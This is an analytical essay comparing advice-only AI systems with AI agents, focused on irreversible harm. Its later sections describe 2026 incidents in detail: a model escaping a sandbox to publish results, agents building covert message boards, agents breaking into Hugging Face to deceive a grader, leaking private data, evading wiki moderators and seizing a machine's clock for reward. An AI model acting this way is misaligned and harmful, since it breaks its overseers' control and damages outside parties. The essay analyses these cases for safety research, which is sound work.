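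*Tools want to become agents* describes another route to the same outcome. If someone asks an advice-only system for the best plan to reach a goal, it may recommend running itself as an agent, since it could be the most capable resource its owner has. This happens only if the request is open-ended and a person accepts the plan.

A different worry, specific to the Scientist AI, is the "safety tax", meaning what developers give up to make a system safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare the conditions under which seven safety techniques might fail, and they identify this tax as a central weakness of the Scientist AI. They expect the Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have strong reasons to use something else even if it were perfectly safe.

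This is a forecast about a system that nobody has built at full scale. It holds only if the new training method produces a weaker model and the people choosing between systems care more about performance than safety. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could accept a weaker model because they face less competition. They also rank the Scientist AI among the techniques with the fewest ways to fail. Their objection doesn't apply to a laboratory that restricts an ordinary leading model to giving advice, because that system is as capable as the agent, although it has to wait for people to act.

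### Keeping mistakes cheap

The competition argument is a reason to expect that laboratories will use agents, but not that they can do so safely. For safety, supporters rely on measures that let people restore what an agent has changed or limit what it can damage.

Suppose a laboratory repeats the deception part of Chen and colleagues' study, in which agents retrain a small model called Gemma-2-2B. As in the original study, the laboratory saves copies of the code, limits training to 30 minutes, and uses a separate evaluation program with test data that the agents can't read. It adds hourly snapshots of the whole disk, a separate copy of the data for the agents to work on, and passwords or keys that expire after an hour.

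| Step | Measure | What people can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites the training code | Version control, which saves every version | The edit | Results from faulty runs, which someone must find and repeat |
| It changes or deletes training data | A separate working copy | Any change, by copying the original again | Models that already learned from the altered data |
| It damages files elsewhere on the disk | Hourly snapshots | Everything up to the last snapshot | Up to an hour of lost work |
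| It trains the model | A compute quota, with the original weights stored separately | The new weights, by deleting them | Up to 30 minutes of chip time |
| It submits the model for scoring | A separate evaluator | A wrong score, by repeating the test | If test questions leaked, methods that the agent fitted to them |
| It opens a storage system | A short-lived credential | Nothing, though access soon ends | Whatever it read, changed or sent in the meantime |
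| The laboratory gives the model to users | Staged access, starting with a few employees | The release, by returning users to the old model | What the model has already told them or done for them |

Version control, snapshots and separate copies let people restore an earlier state. Quotas, expiring credentials and staged access can't undo damage, but they limit how much occurs before somebody notices. With the quota, even 150 useless training runs waste only 75 hours of chip time. All of these measures must be outside the agent's control, so that it can't, for example, delete the snapshots or renew its own credentials.

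The credential is the weakest of the measures. A model the size of Gemma-2-2B takes up roughly 5 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 40 seconds, so an hour is more than enough time. Sending out Gemma's weights would do no harm because they are already public, but the loss of an unreleased model's weights would be permanent.

Chen and colleagues could safely wait until the runs had ended to look for much of the cheating, because the agents had produced only small models and entries on an internal ranking. They threw out the bad entries and lost little. The same check would come too late if an agent had sent a confidential model to an outside server.

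Research agents may not need every permission that makes such losses possible. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' internet access in the experiment on agreeing with users' false beliefs, performance did not detectably fall. Removing the agents' shared record of results cut the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. Chen and colleagues tried each change only once, and the agents without internet access still had the literature survey. If the result holds up, a laboratory could block the agents' main route to outsiders with little harm to this kind of research.

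### Pause, repair, restore

Limits set in advance won't cover every mistake. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an internal model built for very long tasks behaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had given the model only to a limited group of employees and was monitoring its work. The company paused access after several incidents.

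The company then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions on a task, because steps that look acceptable one by one can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

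Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

The general argument is that tests before release can never match all the conditions of real use. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 sessions. A test of 100 sessions has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, while limited use over 2,000 sessions has an 86% chance. If OpenAI finds the failure while only a few employees have access, it can fix the model before many more people depend on it.

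The replay is useful but not strong evidence. OpenAI gave no numbers, chose the cases itself, and noted that the model doesn't always repeat the same bad action in a reconstructed situation. One of the "minor" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out before running. We also can't learn much about rare failures from a few weeks without a serious incident.

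A more basic objection is that rolling back a deployment doesn't undo what OpenAI's model did outside it. Pausing the model or restoring an older version affects only what the system does next. Neither recalls a message from its recipients or removes copied files from somebody else's computer. In one case, an OpenAI model escaped a sandbox to post a public code submission. OpenAI closed the submission soon afterward, but other people had already used the result. A rollback also can't undo an intrusion into another organization's systems, as in the Hugging Face hacking incident that METR investigated.

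This objection also limits the argument from rare failures. In the example, 2,000 sessions produce two failures on average. If each one corrupts a working copy of some data, the laboratory learns something valuable with little harm. But if each one sends out the weights of an unreleased model, the first failure already causes the loss that the trial was meant to prevent. Staged access therefore needs to widen both the group of users and the agent's permissions, adding permissions in order of how well people can undo their effects. A month of safe work on copied data gives the laboratory some reason to trust an agent with more copied data, but much less reason to let it send files to outsiders.

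## The case that advice can also do lasting harm

If a laboratory uses its AI only for advice, people send the files, start the training runs and release the models themselves. But if they act on wrong advice, the damage can be as permanent as damage from an agent's mistake.

The decision with the most at stake is whether to deploy a new model. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describe how a laboratory could deploy a dangerous model even though no person or AI involved wanted to do harm. In their scenario, agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next model is safe. This research produces an overall estimate of the probability that the model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the model, which then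 helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be convincing but badly wrong.

### How a safety assessment goes wrong

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear test of success. Others require judgment, and on some of these human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Their historical example is the aether, a medium nineteenth-century physicists believed light needed to travel through. Most physicists accepted it without good evidence until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity forced them to give it up.

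A laboratory that is wrong about a powerful model may find out only after the model has done serious damage, so it has to get some of its judgments about the model right the first time. Physicists, by contrast, could be wrong about light for decades without doing serious harm.

One such judgment is how much a test reveals about real use. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they measure something else, such as honesty in made-up situations. Counting the lies in the deception experiment is easy, but it is much harder to tell whether fewer lies in the tests mean fewer lies to customers.

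Another example is advice on how to combine many results. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous and runs ten studies. A safe model passes all of them, while a dangerous one has a 30% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a dangerous model passes all ten with a probability of 0.3^10, or about 0.000006. Ten passes then reduce the probability of danger to about 1 in 680,000.

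Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that lets a dangerous model pass everything. The probability of danger after ten passes is then

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 1 in 81

Even if each study is sound on its own, the laboratory is overconfident by a factor of more than 8,000 because it treated the studies as independent.

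Chen and colleagues, whose agents repaired small models, acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is this hard to supervise.

### Which reasons apply to advice

People also make mistakes in research, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. They offer arguments rather than measurements, and they write about agents. However, most of the reasons concern what a reviewer reads, whether an agent or a person ran the experiment.

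During training, developers reward a model for work that human raters approve of, which tends to remove the mistakes raters notice and leave the ones they don't. This applies equally to an ordinary chatbot that only gives advice. It shouldn't apply to the Scientist AI, whose designers want to exclude any reward for how people respond to its answers.

Models also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. An advice-only system could suggest the same name. The person creating the file then has an extra chance to catch the mistake, but only if they know the name matters.

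Correlated errors are as much of a problem with advice as with actions. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A laboratory that asks one system a hundred questions may get the same bias in every answer.

The volume of research is a smaller problem. Agents can produce results faster than people can read them, which pushes reviewers to hurry. With an advice-only system, the number of experiments is limited to what people can run. But the system can still produce any amount of analysis, and a tired reader may skim that too.

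Finally, making a very advanced AI safe may require arguments that no person can follow. This problem applies fully to advice-only systems, since they can only offer arguments.

Agents do add some problems. When an agent tests a model, it decides which behaviors to look for, how to interpret an ambiguous conversation and which results to present. With an advice-only system, the staff make these decisions or at least see the proposals. Cheating on a test also requires access to the test. Bowkis and colleagues cite a result in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. But they also cite one in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples, and a system needs no special access to make a false report.

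### Three reviews and one blind spot

The usual remedy for undetected errors is more review. If each of three independent reviews catches 70% of errors, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% get through. But suppose that 20% of errors are of a kind that none of the reviewers can see, and that each reviewer catches 70% of the rest. Then

share missed = 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.22

Out of 1,000 errors, about 222 get through instead of 27. A fourth review lowers that only to about 206, and no number of further reviews brings it below 200. The comparison is slightly unfair, because each reviewer with the blind spot catches only 56% of all errors. But if the reviewers caught enough of the visible errors to reach 70% overall, about 202 would still get through.

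A catch rate of 70% is realistic for current AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. This 7% blind spot is much smaller than the one in the example, but omissions are especially worrying in a safety assessment, where the most important flaw may be a test that nobody ran. Subtle errors are also harder to find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtlest planted errors, while the weakest missed most of even the blatant ones.

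Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation (φ) of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Better models may not solve this. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which the larger, more accurate ones had more highly correlated errors.

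Human reviewers may have different blind spots from AI, but working separately doesn't guarantee that they will. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently developed 27 versions of the same software. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and a likely reason is that some cases were hard.

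Reviewers also lose independence when they see each other's answers. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, an AI listed all of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. They recommend that doctors record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. A laboratory could easily have its reviewers do the same with safety assessments.

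An AI agent that contributed only information led Anthropic to publish a false count of security incidents. In July 2026 the company reported three cases in which its models had entered outside computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on a search by an AI agent to decide which records to examine, and the search missed a set of them. Staff noticed the gap in August because they had a separate reason to return to the original records, which they were assembling for METR, and they found a fourth case. A much wider search then found nothing else of similar severity.

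An outside reviewer who doesn't see those records can't correct this kind of error. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of another Anthropic document and was based solely on the company's own report. Such a review can find weak reasoning but is unlikely to find an incident the report leaves out.

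### Code and data that people run

Advice often comes as something a person can use directly. An engineer might ask for a script to delete old copies of a model, skim its 200 lines and run it. If the script selects the wrong folder, it deletes that folder just as an agent would. It may do more damage than an agent in a sandbox, because it runs with the engineer's permissions, which can be much broader.

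Careful reading reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) summarizes a test on 11 sabotaged AI safety projects. The best AI reviewer ranked a sabotaged project as more suspicious than a sound one about 77% of the time, and people with AI help did slightly worse.

Training data can be harder to check, because the harm may depend on what a model learns from the data as a whole. In a deliberate stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that training data can pass an automated screen and still make a model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026). The problem can also arise when nobody is trying to avoid detection. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), two automated screens found almost nothing harmful in data that misaligned a model, although they flagged most of the openly harmful data used for comparison.

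If nobody notices the problem until the laboratory has published the weights, the mistake is permanent, even though a person approved both the data and the release.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Human decisions are a safeguard only if people reject bad advice. Wharton School researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested whether they do by giving people reasoning problems and a chatbot secretly programmed to be right or wrong. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, while wrong advice lowered it by 15. In one experiment, the 359 participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

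On these figures, advice that is right more than 37.5% of the time improves accuracy on average, since 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625. That is a good reason to use it for ordinary work. But the average is a poor guide to irreversible decisions, because one wrong answer about releasing a model could do more harm than many right answers prevent.

A safety team also needs to be able to say that it doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure film details, chosen because the AI usually got them wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% while raising average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying for correct answers and charging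 for wrong ones raised accuracy with AI only to 17%.

Film trivia is very different from a safety review, and experts with more time might do better. The evidence from doctors is only partly reassuring. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73.3% for those who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. Consulting the AI was optional.

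Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from an AI that gave its sources. The AI led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. But the sources also made wrong advice more convincing. When the AI was wrong and a doctor had initially been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if the sources seemed not to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they seemed to support it, though these numbers are small.

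People don't always follow advice completely. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean pension savers received either a cautious or an aggressive recommendation, and about 37% of the difference between the two carried through to their final choices. Partial trust works well for a pension because a saver can choose something in between, but it helps less when a laboratory faces a yes-or-no decision about publishing a model's weights.

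The system may also be better at arguing than the people who check it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI and elite debaters tried to change people's views on British policy, and AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further. Its advantage over debaters given extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, which suggests that short answers could reduce the risk. The AI was instructed to persuade members of the public, so the effect on specialists who ask for a technical assessment could be much smaller.

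Trust may also change over time. Oberman models the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice, ε, as

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly each answer builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.02, someone who starts by ignoring the system follows it about 60% of the time after ten rounds. In one of Oberman's examples, a system that aims for approval gains nothing by building up reliance in a session of 15 rounds, but does gain in one of 16. Resetting its memory often enough removes that incentive, but can't reverse what people have already done on its advice.

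In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted an AI adviser heavily from the start and became more skeptical only when they learned it had been wrong. Without that feedback, an adviser that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time.

### The reply, and where it fails

Supporters of advice-only systems can accept that advice sometimes does lasting harm and still prefer it. Harm through advice is slower, because somebody has to read the answer and act on it. The answer also leaves a written record, a person has to consent to each step, and anyone can check the advice against other sources. An agent with broad permissions may offer none of these protections.

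This is a good reply for much everyday research. If a system recommends a bad setting for a training run, the run fails, and the team learns to be more careful. When Jones and colleagues told people the right answer after each conversation, people followed only 21% of the time when the adviser was one that was always wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, a small payment and immediate feedback raised the rejection of wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's work from 20% to 42%, so people still accepted most of it.

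Records are also valuable if they include more than the final answer. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which reviewers looked for hidden flaws in AI-generated research. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when they also had files from the work. An advice-only system has an advantage here because people run the experiments and hold the original results, which the AI cannot alter.

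The reply is much weaker for a safety assessment. Extra time helps only if somebody learns something during it, and a false assessment can be just as convincing a month later. The person who approves the release consents to it, but may have no way to check the assessment's conclusion. Asking for a fuller explanation may not help either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected wrong advice 43.8% of the time with the simplest display and 35.4% with the most detailed one. People may later learn from the written record what went wrong, but they can't recall published weights.

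Checking other sources fails when they share the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues discuss splitting a hard judgment into easier parts that people can check, but they know of no satisfactory method for recombining the parts when their errors are correlated. The problem grows if many people use the same system. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) warns that people who defer to the same few systems on personal questions will make similar decisions. If five laboratories ask one system whether a type of safety test is adequate and it wrongly says yes, all five may release dangerous models within weeks. Each release would have its own record and a person's signature, and a laboratory that checked with the other four would find that they agreed.

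## Have agents taken steps that could not be undone?

AI agents have already done things that nobody can fully reverse. In the best-documented cases from 2026, people repaired most of the machines and accounts involved but could not take back information that had reached others. Advice alone could have led people to take some, but not all, of the same steps.

### A contest entry that OpenAI withdrew too late

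The clearest case from research work involves the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI gave the task to the long-running internal model that it later paused access to. The model found a better way to shrink the adjustments to the weights toward the end of training, which significantly improved its result. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions and submitted its results on GitHub as a proposed code change that anyone can read.

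OpenAI had built the sandbox to block outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the method. Earlier models gave up on the submission when they could not get out. The conflicting instructions may explain why the model tried GitHub, but they don't excuse spending an hour getting around the block. The model could have stopped safely by posting to Slack and asking about the rest.

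OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several participants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, with step counts falling from 3,030 to 2,890. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, produced one of the six while the company Prime Intellect was testing it on the contest. The model came across OpenAI's submission, used the method and gave credit.

Even if the organizers struck out all six records, the participants would still know the method. The harm was small, and the contest probably benefited. But OpenAI lost the choice of whether and when to publish the method, a choice that would have been worth far more if the method had been a commercial secret for training its largest models.

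An advice-only system could have proposed the same method, but a person would then have tested it and posted it to Slack, or perhaps read the contest rules and posted it to GitHub by mistake. Advice could therefore have led to the same irreversible publication only if that person had overlooked or ignored OpenAI's instruction.

### Three warnings before a break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the first signs to the spring, when the agents were doing much more ordinary work.

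On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get online through an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. It failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. They didn't have to break into anything, because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials.

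On May 26, agents reached the internet through the store. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access around that time. Also on May 26, other agents used six publicly exposed access tokens to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence linking these writes to the July break-in.

The next warning came from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. On June 26, agents taking the test gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

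On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic brought the store down. Responders discovered the break-in, took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store. But the incident response leaders did not understand how important the messages were. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again early the next day.

OpenAI had warnings 46, 14 and 6 days before its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

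The rebuild in early July removed the messages but did not change the models. Some of the agents that set up the next message board had trained while the first one was available. OpenAI's later review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model. Behavior that training has rewarded is stored in the weights, so restoring a damaged machine from a clean copy does not remove it. To undo that behavior, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

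### How 700 agents joined an attack

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them used the new message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

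Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed in the intended way. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. On these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents found a shortcut to the correct answers. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their records and disqualify any agent that used a shortcut. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had no such check, and an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answer. Hundreds of agents instead looked for ways to deceive the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

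The attack began with user credentials that an agent found exposed online on July 10. The next day, agents used weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing to obtain secrets from its servers and then run their own commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to administrative access in several of the company's computing clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Activity dropped early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest of the agents on July 13.

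The agents' reasoning shows that many recognized the attack as outside their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in.

A few agents held back. One identified the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose to do neither, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third found access to an email account and asked the board whether it should write to a dataset's owner for permission to see the data. Another agent vetoed the message as an attempt to manipulate a person, and no email went out.

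These decisions probably prevented harm that would have been difficult to repair. But a laboratory can't count on an agent to object, and none of these agents told a human about the problem. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. In one, the agent reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its job, and in another, it saw no user it could notify. An easy partial remedy for the lack of reporting is to give every agent a way to contact a person and to say in the task that it may report the task as impossible.

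OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published version and set the investigation's scope, which excluded the warnings from training and the later break-in at OpenAI. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found errors in the agents' analysis and couldn't rule out that the agents had deliberately deceived them. The main numbers are more reliable than the explanations of why particular agents acted as they did, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that had sent them.

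### What people could restore

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data.

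On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into its own infrastructure. They had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realized on July 20 that the two incidents were probably connected.

| What the agents did | How people responded | What the response could not undo |
|---|---|---|
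| Took credentials from Hugging Face | Revoked and replaced them | Anything the agents read or copied first |
| Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | Rebuilt the machines | The staff time, and any confidential data already taken |
| Broke into OpenAI's software store and a computing cluster | Removed the agents' accounts, began rebuilding the cluster and cut research agents off from the store | The agents' access to secrets before the repair |
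| Learned bad habits during training | Locked away the weights and stopped training and using the model | The compute and research time already spent |
| Copied private data into public datasets | Deleting the files would stop new downloads | Copies that anybody made before then |

The last row is the clearest irreversible step in the incident. In one case, agents downloaded a 16-megabyte private archive of test material, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. A stranger who downloaded the parts would also need the key to read them. Another agent copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one. Even if nobody misused the material, its owners can no longer be sure that it is private. Test material is especially vulnerable because a future model may train on the answers, though the owner can write new questions.

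OpenAI's handling of its own model shows how hard it is to track copies, even inside one company. By July 23, the company had reported that it had shut down every job using that family of models and locked the weights. On July 29, it found another version still in light use and shut that down too. It moved the weights to restricted storage instead of destroying them, so it can still investigate them and delete them later.

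In one case, agents replaced a trusted piece of software in OpenAI's store with a version they controlled. Any machine that fetched it could have run their code. OpenAI found no sign that any did, but that outcome depended on luck. If people find such a replacement early, deleting it is enough, but once other machines have run it, people have to work out what each of those machines did.

An advice-only system could have explained to a criminal how to break into Hugging Face, but the criminal would have had to do the work. Hugging Face's record of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. At one minute each, a person would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, to carry them out. The agents took a few days, and no human had decided to attack anyone. If OpenAI had given the same impossible tasks to a system without tools, the most likely bad result would have been a made-up answer,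 which someone could have checked and thrown away.

### The German wiki and the Australian portal

Between May and July, OpenAI agents working on a different set of tasks turned DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site that visitors can edit, into another message board. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The pages contained tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors.

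*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents working on some kind of web research exercise rather than a hacking test. The tasks seem to have had a time limit, so the agents left one another answers. The first link collections appeared on DseWiki on May 24, and a moderator cleaned them up on June 2. From June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, more than one a minute.

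A wiki edit is usually easy to reverse, but these agents worked against the cleanup. On June 19 they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Removing 15,000 edits at 30 seconds each would take 125 hours, and at their peak the agents could have added material as quickly as a single moderator removed it. Activity dropped to zero on June 22, apart from a short burst in early July. The researchers think OpenAI shut the agents down, because the activity ended soon after visits to the site from addresses linked to the company.

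Volunteers could therefore repair most of the damage to the wiki, but only by spending a lot of time on it. The advice on evading monitors is harder to erase. Anyone could copy it while it was public, and the researchers have since published the data they collected, which helps others study the incident but also means that deleting the wiki pages would no longer remove the text from the internet.

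An advice-only system with no internet connection could not have edited the wiki. But many chatbots that people use only for advice can look things up online, and the agents were also supposed to have only controlled access to the web. Willison thinks OpenAI wrongly assumed that a request to read a page could never change it, when on some old sites it can. LawZero's latest design for the Scientist AI also lets separate code carry out searches, so its builders would need to make sure those searches cannot edit pages. Such a system should have no reason to leave messages for itself, but a mistaken request could still change a page.

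Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay matters even if the agent did little harm, because until Australian officials knew about the breach, they could not trace what the agent had seen or preserve the logs. With an advice-only system, a person would have had to enter the portal, and that person could have told the government the same day.

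### Ordinary accidents

Agents cause some irreversible losses without breaking into anything or trying to cheat. In Garikaparthi and colleagues' ResearchGym, one agent killed every running process. Killing a program doesn't delete the files it has already saved, so the loss depends mainly on how recently it saved its work. ResearchGym uses isolated containers, where the worst case is losing one short, inexpensive run, but on a shared machine the same command could end a colleague's training run that had been going for several days.

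OpenAI's long-running model issued a similar command, which timed out, when it had too many stuck file searches and nothing else would respond. The command was an overreaction to a real problem, and an experienced engineer might have made the same mistake late at night.

Wijk and colleagues describe an agent in the Hugging Face incident whose sandbox crashed and restarted, which seemed to get its test program working again. Other agents thought a restart could help them too, and one volunteered to crash its own sandbox, but it never came back. Within ten minutes, the others had declared the loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

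OpenAI lost only one test run as a result, but the same reasoning would be dangerous with valuable data. The agents had seen one crash reverse itself and assumed the next one would too. An agent that has once recovered a deleted file might delete another without checking for a backup. Agents can also cause damage without taking a risky step, as in the July 4 outage at OpenAI's software store, which resulted from the volume of their traffic.

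Restricting a system to advice offers the least protection against accidents like these, because an engineer with a frozen machine might get the same command from a chatbot and paste it in without thinking. But the engineer may know that a colleague's job is running on the machine, which an agent may have no way of knowing.

### From hacking tests to research

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. When OpenAI later gave agents the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, their tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. An automatic reviewer that checks risky commands would have flagged most of the dangerous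 ones.

These are preliminary results from OpenAI's own experiments, and even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. Suppose 5% of runs attack something without the safeguards, and 0.05% do with them. A batch of 20,000 runs with the safeguards would still include about ten attacks. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

Research agents may also lack those safeguards. OpenAI says research workloads often lack the protections it uses in products. The early warnings in May came from a spreadsheet and a protein database, not from hacking tasks. In another training exercise, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time stamp. The site had no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine and changed its clock. Another agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing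 it, got into where the original was stored and copied it. Both agents received a reward, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did.

Research has some of the same features. Runs are long, a program often scores the result, and some problems have no solution. In ExploitGym, agents were more likely to join the message board when they had a harder task or more room to reason. A laboratory would want to give an agent looking for a discovery both harder tasks and more room to reason.

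But an agent in a hacking test has already been told to break into one program, so breaking into another is a small further step. A research agent with a working training method hasn't been told to break into anything. In the NanoGPT case, a model still escaped from its sandbox just to submit a result. That is one case, though, and the earlier models that faced the same obstacle gave up.

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence of how far current agents can get and how easily people can miss the signs, but much weaker evidence of how often an agent would attack anything during a normal experiment. The NanoGPT case and the training exercises are closer to normal research, but OpenAI selected them because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens either.

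### The records that would give a rate

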